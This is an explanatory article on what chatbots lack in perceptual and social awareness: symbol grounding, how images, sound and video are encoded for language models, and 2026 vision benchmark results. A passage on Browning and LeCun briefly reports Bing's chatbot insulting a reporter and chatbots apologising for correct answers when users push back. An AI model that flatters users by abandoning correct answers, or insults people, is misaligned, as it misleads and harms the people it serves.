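# What chatbots lack in perceptual and social awareness, and the research to add it

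## What does it mean that chatbots lack perceptual and social awareness?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, programs that acquired most of their abilities from written text. People in conversation also rely on information that nobody writes down. They can see the room they are in, and they often hear that something is wrong before the speaker mentions it. Critics have argued for years that chatbots lack this awareness, and that this limits how intelligent we should consider them. Most of these critics wrote when chatbots handled only text. Developers have since connected chatbots to cameras and microphones, which answers only part of the criticism.

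### What a language model takes in

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple mathematical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It reads and writes tokens, which in a text-only model are words or pieces of words, each converted into a list of numbers. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the limits of these systems, describes how they are trained. Developers feed the network a stretch of text with the last word missing, and the network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", it should rate "deserved" and "expected" as likely and "grapes" as very unlikely. A separate program then works out which connections to change, and by how much, to make the actual next word more probable. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of web pages, books and transcripts. GPT-3,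 which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion adjustable values.

Further training turns the language model into a chatbot. Human workers compare several replies to the same prompt and pick the best, and developers adjust the model to favour replies of that sort. The model learns much of its politeness at this stage, but the workers' choices don't record how a particular user's face changed on reading a reply.

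A text-only model receives nothing but a string of tokens. If a user types "I'm fine", the string is the same whether the user is smiling or crying, alone or on a crowded train. The string also lacks tone of voice, which people rely on heavily to tell sarcasm from sincerity. The model runs only when a message arrives, so it can't tell a reply sent after four seconds from one sent after four days unless other software adds timestamps.

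Text contains plenty of information about faces, rooms and feelings, since novelists and forum users describe them constantly. A text-only model can therefore describe well how embarrassed people generally behave, but it has no means of finding out that its user is embarrassed now. The word "awareness" refers to this current information.

### Awareness as a testable ability

Perceptual awareness is the ability to pick up and use current information about the physical surroundings through images, sound or video. Social awareness is the ability to pick up and use information about what people attend to, feel, believe and want, and how they are related. Researchers can test either ability by changing the information and checking whether the system's behaviour changes to match.

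Neither definition requires consciousness. An automatic door responds to people who approach it, and nobody supposes that it experiences anything. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in their research review, *AI Awareness*. They treat awareness as a functional capacity to represent and reason about oneself and one's surroundings, and consciousness as having a subjective point of view. Nobody has a convincing test for consciousness in a machine, so they recommend measuring awareness instead. They also point to research on implicit learning, which suggests that even people can take in information without being conscious of it.

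Some of the same researchers have since built such a measure. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, put 14,381 questions to 18 language models. The social questions cover other people's beliefs, implied meanings, cultural norms and social cues. In one, a boy wants to go out but has a stomach ache, and he knows what will happen if he tells his mother. The model has to say how he appears. The question states that he has a stomach ache, whereas someone in the room would first have to notice him holding his stomach. On a shorter version that 36 people also took, the best model scored 66.8 out of 100 overall, level with the 66.7 of the strongest human group, a dozen engineers. The overall score covers self-knowledge and planning as well as social questions. This is a respectable result for reasoning about described situations, but it doesn't show whether the model would notice anything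 in a situation that hadn't been described to it.

*AwarenessBench* also proposes awareness as a practical proxy for consciousness, partly because many theorists consider awareness a prerequisite for it. This inference is weak, because a system could meet a prerequisite for consciousness without being conscious. A high awareness score therefore does not show that the system is conscious.

### Where the complaint comes from

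The philosophical version is older than today's chatbots. In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, challenged the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules. In such a system, the rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols, which are arbitrary. People can interpret the symbols as being about horses or the weather, but then the meaning comes from the people. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

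Harnad gave the example of a person who knows no Chinese and has to learn it only from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one unfamiliar string of characters with others, so the reader never learns what any word refers to. Codebreakers have managed something close to this with ancient scripts, but they could draw on a first language and a lifetime of experience. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary, and he considered that the fairer comparison with a purely symbolic machine.

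Harnad foresaw the suggestion of attaching a camera and thought it underrated the difficulty, because most of the work is in picking out the things that words refer to. To call a horse a horse, a system needs to find features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys at any distance and from any angle. He proposed that neural networks might learn such features from sensory input and so connect a set of basic names to the world. Other words could then get their meaning by description. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

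Applying Harnad's argument to language models takes some care, because they are neural networks, which he did not count as symbol systems. But a network that learns only from text is much like the reader with the dictionary, since every token it meets is explained by other tokens. Researchers still disagree about whether a model needs grounding, a link between its words and what they are about, before anyone can credit it with understanding. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad now holds that training on pictures merely produces a Chinese-image dictionary, while *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the view that the right statistical patterns, caused in the right way, would be enough.

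Thirty years after Harnad's paper, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) turned the worry into a research programme for their own field. Their paper, *Experience Grounds Language*, sorts language-learning systems into five widening "world scopes" by how much of the world they have access to. The narrowest is a corpus (a curated collection of texts), followed by the internet, perception, embodiment (acting on physical things) and the social world.

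Bisk and colleagues illustrated the differences by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system trained on a small corpus can learn little more than that all three words are nouns for things people can hold. Internet text may add that oranges and baseballs roll. Video would show that an orange gives when squeezed, though a system that had only watched would probably misjudge the force. An agent that had handled all three could see why both answers are good, because an orange has roughly the weight and texture of a baseball but can be peeled and eaten like a banana. The social scope concerns how words affect people. "Don't be a fool!" can be playful to one listener and hurtful to another who once struggled at school, and a speaker learns which by saying such things and seeing how people react. They added that this last scope implies an agent that persists and experiences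 time.

A system belongs to the perception scope only if its task requires perception, and to the social scope only if reaching its goals requires cooperation with a human. The condition on perception has held up well because it exposes a common flaw in tests. If a model still answers questions about a photograph correctly after someone removes the photograph, the questions were not measuring sight.

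By these conditions, most research in 2020 was still in the internet scope. Bisk and colleagues also thought that progress from text was running out. On one test of predicting the last word of a passage, models with 1.5 to 17 billion adjustable values had scored within a few points of each other, and a further tenfold increase in size had added only eight points. Their forecast of what language models could achieve has held up poorly. Large AI systems have since earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Yale Review essay. That success does not refute their other argument, that a system cannot learn what is in front of it from any amount of stored text.

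The complaint reached a wider public after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, held up a sheet of paper with both hands during a podcast and predicted that ChatGPT would not know what happened if he let go with one. TheWrap's *Do Chatbots Get Us Any Closer to Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?* reported that ChatGPT said the paper would tilt towards the hand that had let go. The paper actually swung towards the hand still holding it. LeCun argued that hardly anybody describes such things in writing, and that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language. The demonstration was good at the time, but single failures like this are poor long-term evidence because a later model can learn the answer from text once people write about the example.

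In March 2023, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun made a social version of the argument in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, just after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had called a reporter ugly and declared love to strangers. They began with the many ways a person can say the wrong thing. A remark can be true but cruel, badly timed or wrong in tone. People mostly avoid these mistakes because shared norms govern even small exchanges, such as ordering a meal, and because other people punish violations, for example by refusing a second date to someone who offended them on the first. People also feel the norms through shame and anger, which help them predict how others will take a joke.

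Browning and LeCun argue that a chatbot loosely follows these norms because most of the text it learned from does, but it is not bound by them. A slightly different prompt will make it produce a conspiracy theory, which is also statistically plausible text. It will apologise for a correct answer if the user says the answer is wrong. They concluded that chatbots "aren't motivated by what others think or how they are reacting".

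That conclusion conflates a lack of information with a lack of motive. A text-only chatbot could not see or hear how the user was reacting, whatever its developers wanted, and a camera and microphone can in principle fix that. They cannot give the chatbot a motive, such as a reputation to protect. Social awareness covers only the information, so even if a chatbot read its users very well, Browning and LeCun could still say, without contradicting themselves, that it did not care about them.

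### Three complaints in one

"Chatbots lack awareness" can mean that the system cannot receive the relevant information, that it receives the information but uses it poorly, or that it receives the information only at set moments. These problems need different remedies and different tests.

A woman is practising a wedding speech to a chatbot on her laptop. She stops for six seconds at a line about her late father. Her voice shakes when she goes on, and she looks close to tears.

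If the chatbot handles only text, it gets a transcript of the speech from dictation software. The transcript includes the words, perhaps with one of them repeated, but not the silence, the voice or the face, and the chatbot recommends a shorter opening. A more capable model would do little better, because it wouldn't receive the missing information either. The chatbot needs an input for sound and images. Developers add one either with an encoder, a network that turns sound and images into vectors a language model can use, or by training a single network on text, images and sound from the start. OpenAI added live video input to ChatGPT for paying users in December 2024. In *OpenAI: Voice mode FAQ*, the programmer Simon Willison described introducing his chickens to it by name and said it identified each of them later in the same conversation.

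With the camera on, the chatbot receives roughly what a friend across the table would see and hear, but it can still misread her. It has to notice the pause, work out whether she is grieving or has lost her place in her notes (the line about her father is the best clue), and then choose a response, which might be to keep quiet. A mistake at any of these steps may lead to the same useless remark about pacing. A kind reply doesn't prove much either, since a chatbot that tells every nervous speaker to take a breath will sometimes be right by luck. Based on the condition that Bisk and colleagues set for perception, a tester can rerun the conversation without the video and sound and see whether the reply changes. The tester can also describe the pause and the tears to the chatbot in words. If its reply is now good, the fault was in seeing or hearing, not in reasoning about people.

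Bad timing can spoil the conversation even when the chatbot reads her correctly. A turn-based system takes in a whole message before it replies, and takes in nothing new while replying. It may treat her six seconds of silence as the end of the message and interrupt her at a bad moment. Or it may wait until she has finished and offer sympathy minutes late, when a friend would have nodded or murmured as she spoke. If she begins to cry while the chatbot is answering, it keeps talking. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a 2026 article on OpenAI's voice models, compares turn-based systems to a walkie-talkie, on which people alternate, and full-duplex systems to a telephone, on which both people can talk and listen at once.

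Users can talk to a leading chatbot of late 2026 and show it live video, so it no longer has the problem of a missing channel. It has overcome the limit of fixed turns mainly for sound. The voice models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) listen while they speak and can stay quiet while a user thinks, but they launched in July without live video, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. The complaint that chatbots make poor use of what the channels deliver still holds, more clearly for vision than for dealing with people.

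## How is a language model given sight and hearing?

A camera records a picture as a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue, and a microphone records sound as thousands of pressure readings a second. A language model instead takes a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers of a fixed length, with one vector for each token. To give the model sight or hearing, developers have to turn the picture or sound into vectors of that length and then train the model to use them.

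### From pixels to words

Most language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly update each token's vector with information from other tokens' vectors. This process, called attention, requires computation that grows with the square of the number of tokens, which rules out treating every pixel as a token. An image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels would need 1,254,400 tokens. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead cut each image into square patches and treated each patch as a token. An image of H by W pixels contains N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels. With patches of 40 by 40 pixels, the example image has 28 × 28 = 784 patches.

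Each of these patches holds 40 × 40 × 3 = 4,800 numbers. In the simplest design, the network arranges them in a row and multiplies them by a matrix of adjustable values to produce a vector of the right length. Inkling-Small, an open model from the company Thinking Machines Lab, uses patches of this size. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026), it converts each patch into 4,096 numbers with a small four-layer network. The network also needs each patch's position, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a vector to mark it. These position vectors initially contain no information about rows and columns, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours.

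The patch vectors then join the text in a single sequence. If a user sends a photo of a menu and asks "How much is the soup?", the model receives 784 patch vectors and a few word tokens, and predicts its reply one token at a time from all of them. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the usual training method, in which developers count only the errors on text tokens, so the model never has to reproduce the picture. Training therefore preserves a visual detail only to the extent that it helps predict text. Training on a menu photo captioned "lunch in Lisbon", for example, does nothing to preserve the prices.

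Suppose the soup costs 4.50 and the decimal point is three pixels across. It fills 9 of the 1,600 pixels in its patch. It has to change the patch's vector enough for later layers to tell 4.50 from 450, and those layers must have learned that the difference matters. (The model may also guess that no soup costs 450, which is one reason why tests of vision are hard to design.)

Software may resize the image of the menu before the model processes it, which could make the decimal point unreadable. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 models allow at most 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, depending on the setting. Software rescales the image to fit the limit and rounds each side down to a multiple of 48 pixels, because each token covers a square of 48 by 48 pixels. The table applies this rule to the menu. Its last column shows how many tokens a minute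 of video would use at one frame per second, if the model handled every frame as a still image of this size.

| Setting | Side of image after resizing | Image tokens | Width of decimal point | Tokens per minute of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 patches, no resizing | 1,120 pixels | 784 | 3 pixels | 47,040 |
| Gemma 4, limit 1,120 | 1,584 pixels | 1,089 | 4.2 pixels | 65,340 |
| Gemma 4, limit 280 | 768 pixels | 256 | 2.1 pixels | 15,360 |
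| Gemma 4, limit 70 | 384 pixels | 64 | 1 pixel | 3,840 |

Enlarging the picture, as in the second row, adds no information but spreads the same detail over more tokens. Shrinking it can sharply reduce accuracy. On questions about infographics, which are full of small print, the 12-billion-value Gemma model scored 88.4 with the highest token limit and 58.7 with a limit of 280. On university-level questions with pictures, its score dropped only from 69.1 to 67.7, presumably because few of those questions depend on tiny details.

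### Attaching an encoder

A language model trained on text cannot interpret raw image patches, so many developers use an encoder that has already learned to connect images with language. The best-known source of such encoders is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

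CLIP learned by matching. Take a batch of N images and their N captions. One encoder turns each image into a vector, another turns each caption into a vector, and the program scales all the vectors to length 1. The similarity sᵢⱼ between image i and caption j is the dot product of their vectors, divided by a number τ (the "temperature") that training also adjusts. The contrastive loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

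L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption i, out of all the images. The loss is low when both probabilities are high for every pair. For example, suppose there are only two captions and τ is at its starting value of 0.07. If an image has a dot product of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other, CLIP gives the right caption a probability of 81%. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so CLIP had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

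They had first tried to predict each caption word by word, but the exact words are hard to guess because people write all sorts of things next to pictures. Matching was about 12 times as efficient, judged by how fast the system learned to recognise everyday categories of object. However, an encoder can match well while ignoring much of the image. If no other caption in the batch mentions a dog on a beach, the encoder can match the picture to its caption without registering how many shells are lying next to the dog.

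CLIP cannot hold a conversation, so in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues joined its image encoder to an open chatbot called Vicuna and named the result LLaVA. Because Vicuna could not use the encoder's output Z directly, they put a projector between the two. Their projector was a single matrix W, which gives H = W·Z. The vectors in H have the same length as Vicuna's word vectors and go into its input sequence with them.

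Training took two stages. Liu and colleagues first used 595,000 images with captions to adjust the projector alone. They then used 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images to adjust the projector and the language model together, and left the encoder unchanged throughout. In both stages they raised the probability of the correct answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

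p(answer | image, instruction) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A version of GPT-4 that accepted only text wrote the instruction examples. It received captions and a list of objects with their coordinates, and wrote questions and answers as if it were looking at the picture. In one example, the captions describe people with luggage around a black SUV in an underground car park, and GPT-4 wrote about the challenge of fitting everything in. It could report that a traveller looked worried only if a caption mentioned it. The method produced training data cheaply but was poorly suited to teaching a model to notice things that people don't write down.

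### Training on images from the start

A model with an attached encoder has usually done most of its training on text before it receives any images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) argues that this limits the model by forcing rich visual information into a space that words have already shaped. Early fusion instead trains one network on text, images and sound from the beginning. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes two early versions. Fuyu-8B projected raw image patches straight into the transformer, while Chameleon converted each image into a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, much like text.

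Developers use the term "early fusion" loosely. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reserves it for a single network with one shared space, and uses "mid-fusion" when separate encoders feed a network that handles all the inputs jointly. But the technical report on the Chinese model *Kimi K2.5* (2026) uses "early vision fusion" for mixing text and image tokens in a constant ratio throughout training, even though the model has an encoder. A clearer description would state when training on images begins and whether there is a separate encoder.

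Current models differ on both points. Kimi K3, the successor to K2.5, has an encoder of 401 million adjustable values in a model of 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. Moonshot AI trained the encoder from random values, together with the language model, by next-token prediction, according to Hugging Face's *MoonViT V2* page. Most Gemma 4 models use encoders that Google kept fixed while training the rest. The 12-billion-value version has no encoder and instead uses a single matrix to turn the 6,912 numbers of each patch into 3,840. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) uses a ready-made encoder but trains on images and text throughout. The companies behind the leading closed chatbots disclose much less about how their models take in images.

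These models also differ in size, data and cost, so comparing their scores can't show which design is best. For *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained their own models from scratch on common data, with the same total computing budget for each design. Models whose encoder learned alongside the language model answered questions about images as well as those whose encoder was trained separately beforehand. Models that saw only text for the first quarter or more of training did worse on these questions, even though they received the same number of images overall.

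Removing the encoder also made the models worse, especially at reading text and charts. Brown and colleagues then gave the shared network 0.4 billion extra values, as many as the encoder had, but most of the gap remained. Placing vision-only parts inside the network's early layers worked about as well as an encoder. A model evidently benefits from having some parts that work only on images, whether they are in a separate encoder or in the network itself. The largest models in the study had 6.4 billion values, so the result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

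Models without an encoder seem to develop something like one. When Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small the same pictures and recordings with different accompanying text, the internal representations of the pictures and recordings hardly changed in roughly the first ten layers. The models also answered questions that required text, image and sound about as well when the researchers kept the three separate through the first 12 layers. These two models therefore made little use of the early layers to combine images and sound, although early fusion allows this from the first layer.

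### Sound, and what a transcript leaves out

Developers cut sound into slices of time, often after converting it into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. The two smallest Gemma 4 models pass 40-millisecond slices of a spectrogram through an audio encoder. Fan, Wang and colleagues, in *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, drop the encoder and project patches of the spectrogram directly into the language model. Gemma 4 12B takes in the 640 raw pressure readings of each slice, with no encoder or spectrogram. Harwath and colleagues found that the model's first three layers compute something very close to a spectrogram from these readings.

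Other systems use a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into codes from a fixed list. A language model can read these codes like words. It can also produce them, and the codec's decoder then turns them into speech.

At one token per 40-millisecond slice, audio takes up 25 tokens a second, or 1,500 a minute. A minute of ordinary speech contains perhaps 150 words, so a transcript needs far fewer tokens, and many voice assistants have worked by transcribing the user and passing on only the text. But the transcript omits most of what makes speech social. "You told him" may be a question, an accusation or a relieved remark, depending on the intonation and stress. A transcript may also leave out laughter, and it doesn't show how fast somebody talks. If two people talk at once, an ordinary transcript puts one after the other, so the reader can't tell that there was an interruption. A plain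 transcript also leaves out pauses, such as the six-second one in the wedding speech, which takes up 150 tokens in Gemma 4's format.

At least some information about the speaker's identity and emotion reaches Gemma 4 12B. Harwath and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of the model's first 12 layers. These classifiers identified the speaker in 85% of recordings and the emotion in 67%. Classifiers working from basic sound features identified the emotion in 35% and almost never identified the speaker. These results don't show whether the chatbot uses this information in conversation. The model also got 23.9% of words wrong on one collection of recordings, in a test that Harwath and colleagues cite. That is about twice the rate of two smaller Gemma models with audio encoders.

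### Video, and what happens between frames

A typical camera records 25 or 30 frames a second, and a chatbot usually receives only some of them. Kimi K3 can hold 1,048,576 tokens at once, one of the larger limits among current models. Video at one frame per second and 784 tokens per frame would reach that limit in 22 minutes. At 30 frames a second, one minute of video would need 1.4 million tokens, exceeding the limit.

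Developers reduce the number of tokens in several ways. The encoder of *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) processes video frames in pairs, so one vector covers the same 14-by-14-pixel square in both. By default, the model also uses a lower resolution than its encoder supports. Kimi K3's encoder merges neighbouring patches and combines information across frames. Long sessions are still difficult. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026), which presents a system that takes in sound and video continuously, lists the rapid build-up of tokens among its limitations.

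Sampling video frames loses short events first. At one frame per second, an expression that lasts 0.3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing in any frame. A single frame of half-closed eyes also doesn't distinguish a blink from drowsiness. Regular movements can disappear too. If someone shakes their head exactly once a second, every frame shows it in the same position and the person seems to be sitting still. When two events happen between the same two frames, their order is uncertain, such as whether a child cried before or after dropping a cup. Sound can fill some of these gaps because the model receives it without interruption. The audio may include the cup breaking even if no frame shows it falling.

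### Looking again

A separate encoder receives the image without the question, so it processes a photo of a menu on a table the same way whether the user asks about the soup or the pattern on the tablecloth. A person would look at different places for each question, and might look again after finding that the soup comes in two sizes. This is active observation, in which each look depends on what the last one showed. A chatbot can approximate it in several ways.

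The simplest way to re-examine an image takes place inside the model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as encoding an image once, as a fixed series of tokens, but points out that a model reasoning step by step may shift its attention among those tokens. It can find the line with the soup and then follow that line to the price. Shifting attention can recover details the model overlooked at first, but not a decimal point that resizing has blurred into the paper, because the tokens don't contain it.

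Cropping can recover lost detail if the software has kept the original file. The model writes a command with the coordinates of a region, and a program cuts out that region, enlarges it and sends it back as a new image. Under Gemma 4's rule with a limit of 280 tokens, the whole menu shrinks to 768 pixels a side and the decimal point to about two pixels. A crop of 280 by 280 pixels from the original would also get 256 tokens, and the decimal point would be about eight pixels wide. But cropping can't supply detail that the camera never recorded. The model also has to select roughly the right region and keep track of where the enlarged piece belongs, which is harder with a tangle of cables than with a menu. Similarly, a program can fetch skipped frames from a stored video, but not from a live feed if the software has already discarded them.

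A model can also write code that measures the image, for example by counting separate patches of colour or checking whether one outline is an exact copy of another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with puzzles that people solve by looking repeatedly. When models from mid-2026 could crop images and run their own code, the best score rose from about a tenth of the puzzles to about half. The gains were largest on puzzles that involved comparing shapes, and much smaller for most models on those that involved following a path.

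The code often failed on realistic textures. In one puzzle, a model had to count the enclosed areas in a network of lines laid out on cobblestones. For a connected network, this equals the number of lines minus the number of junctions plus one. The correct answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10, but the code missed some lines and junctions among the cracks between the stones and got 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. In another puzzle, the code mistook a shaded hedge for a path through a maze. The model marked this route on a picture and accepted the answer, although the route ran through the hedge. The models took 12 to 15 minutes per puzzle with these tools, while people took about half a minute without any.

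## How well do current models see?

By mid-2026, several established vision tests hardly separated the leading models any more. In a comparison that Moonshot AI published in July 2026, five leading models scored between 78.9% and 83.0% on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about pictures such as diagrams and medical scans. They scored between 80.5% and 88.9% on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers.

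These scores depend on more than sight, because a model that knows anatomy can often guess the answer to a question about a scan. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models could answer 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, without seeing the pictures. Some specialised charts also remain difficult. On Chartography, a test that uses charts such as the survival curves in medical trials, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71.0%, according to the results for autumn 2026 models on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page.

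Models have done much worse on pictures that demand careful looking and almost no knowledge.

### Tangled lines and matching shapes

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues published 388 questions based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The tasks include finding two identical patterns, following a line through a tangle, and counting the blocks in a stack, including the hidden ones. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

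In one puzzle, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini followed the newspaper's line correctly but switched lines where the other two crossed, so it swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with children. Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12) took a 20-question version of the test. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 points below the six-year-olds. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because 20 points is only four questions and all the children came from a single school population.

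The scores rose quickly. In Moonshot AI's comparison six months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, close to the adults' scores. However, these models could run Python code, for instance to crop or measure the picture, while the January models worked from the picture alone, so the increase doesn't show how much the models' own sight had improved.

A harder test, ActiveVision, appeared in the same month. Zhang and colleagues, whose puzzles illustrated cropping and measuring in the previous section, designed it to require active observation. It has 17 kinds of puzzle, with five examples of each. A program places the dots, shapes and lines at random so that no short description captures what matters. Twenty scattered dots, for example, form 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction. Someone who described the picture once and then reasoned from the description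 would lack the information needed to answer.

GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 puzzles (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3 (3.5%). Three people solved 96.1% on average. When Zhang and colleagues let models write and run code, Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6%, GPT-5.5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%, at roughly $3 to $8 per puzzle.

The puzzles fall into three families, and the models tend to make a different error in each. Distributed scanning requires counting things spread over the whole picture, such as separate fields in an aerial photograph. Models stop before covering everything, or count neighbouring items as one. They miss a larger share as the true number grows.

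Sequential traversal means following a path, such as a rope through a tangle, and reporting what lies along it. Models tend to guess the path's endpoint from its general shape. On three of these tasks, models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, and no model listed a whole route correctly in any of 18 test runs.

Visual attribute transfer means comparing fine details in different parts of a picture, for example to find which of several panels differ between two versions. The models usually answered that nothing differed. With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 found 27% of the real differences and wrongly reported a difference in 21% of the identical panels. With medium or higher reasoning effort, it missed every real difference and reported no false ones.

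Psychologists would describe this in terms of discrimination, how well a judge tells two classes apart, and response bias, how far the judge leans towards one answer whatever the evidence. The usual measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. GPT-5.5's rates without reasoning give a d′ of about 0.2, so it could barely tell the panels apart. Reasoning pushed it towards the safe answer and did not help it to see the differences.

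Models also lean towards particular answers on a much simpler task. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four commercial models reported which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. In their fast modes, accuracy ranged from 43% for Gemini to 97% for GPT. Each model's errors clustered on one direction, such as right for Gemini and down for Claude. When every symbol on a chart pointed up, Gemini and Claude got almost none right in fast mode. Gemini gave the same answer 96% of the time on repeated trials, so asking it twice would have been a poor way to catch its mistakes.

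### What a scene implies

People looking at a photograph also notice things that it doesn't show directly, such as what happened a moment earlier or whether a car would fit into a gap. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tests models on this ability with 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about videos. Models answer in their own words. Another model checks each answer against human-written criteria, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them.

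Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) prints six example questions, and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 got all six wrong on all three attempts. One question is which way the wind is blowing in a photograph of a striped flag against the sky. The models answered that it was blowing from right to left, but it is blowing towards the camera. Another is whether two more white books would fit on a long shelf of law journals. The models answered that there was too little space, but the books would fit in the existing gaps. Since all three models failed these six examples every time, the examples are harder than the average question.

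GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, the best of the 25 models in the October 2026 paper. Twenty people scored 93.1%. Gemini 4 Argon has since scored 55.4% in Scale Labs's ranking, too small a lead to distinguish the two models. When Guo and colleagues withheld the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%. The questions can therefore rarely be guessed from their wording, so the test meets the condition that Bisk and colleagues set for perception.

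Video was harder than still images for 23 of the 25 models, by 7.3 points on average. Some of this gap comes from how few frames a model receives. The videos average about four and a half minutes, so a limit of 10 frames means one frame roughly every 27 seconds. Raising the limit from 10 to 500 frames improved GPT-6 Astra's video score by 17.9 points.

Guo and colleagues also removed the sound from every video, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would notice a crash off screen. Scale Labs' AudioMultiChallenge uses sound, but it tests spoken dialogue.

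The table gives the top score on each of these tests, with its date. "With tools" means the models could run code, which let them crop or measure what they were shown.

| Test | Questions | Top score without tools | Top score with tools | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 388 | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, January 2026) | 90.5% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 94.1% (16 adults) |
| ActiveVision | 85 | 10.6% (GPT-5.5, July 2026) | 50.6% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 96.1% (3 people) |
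| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 522 | 55.4% (Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026) | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026, on 388 of the questions) | 93.1% (20 people) |

### Do the models fail because they don't look again?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores on ActiveVision to a lack of active observation. Their main evidence is that extra reasoning hardly helped. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the cost per puzzle almost a hundredfold but raised the score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5's score did not improve with 31 times the spending. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 solved two puzzles, the same number as when it received no pictures. Reasoning produces more text, which is of little use if the model doesn't extract new information from the picture while reasoning.

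Other tests gave similar results. Guo and colleagues wanted to test inference, so they rejected questions that someone could answer by enlarging part of the picture. Even so, 53% of the 8,573 failed answers they sorted by cause involved things visible in the picture, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% involved things the viewer had to infer, and only 5% were errors of logic. GPT-6 Astra generally improved with more reasoning effort, but on questions about what is within reach it scored 22% at both medium and maximum effort.

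On another video test, *Perception First* (2026) found that the hardest questions for models were about depth, viewpoint and number. Instructions to work through depth cues lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, apparently because they led the model to override a correct first impression. A model's weak spots evidently depend a good deal on who writes the questions. Models answered nearly all the social questions on this test correctly, but social questions were the hardest kind in Humanity's Sixth Sense for 21 of the 25 models.

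None of this proves that the models fail to look again. A model could return to the right part of the picture and still miss a detail because it is blurred. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes covered two tokens and the model counted three stripes. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes covered eight tokens and the model counted four. The enlargement added no new information and required no decision about where to look, so some of the benefit of cropping must come from having more tokens.

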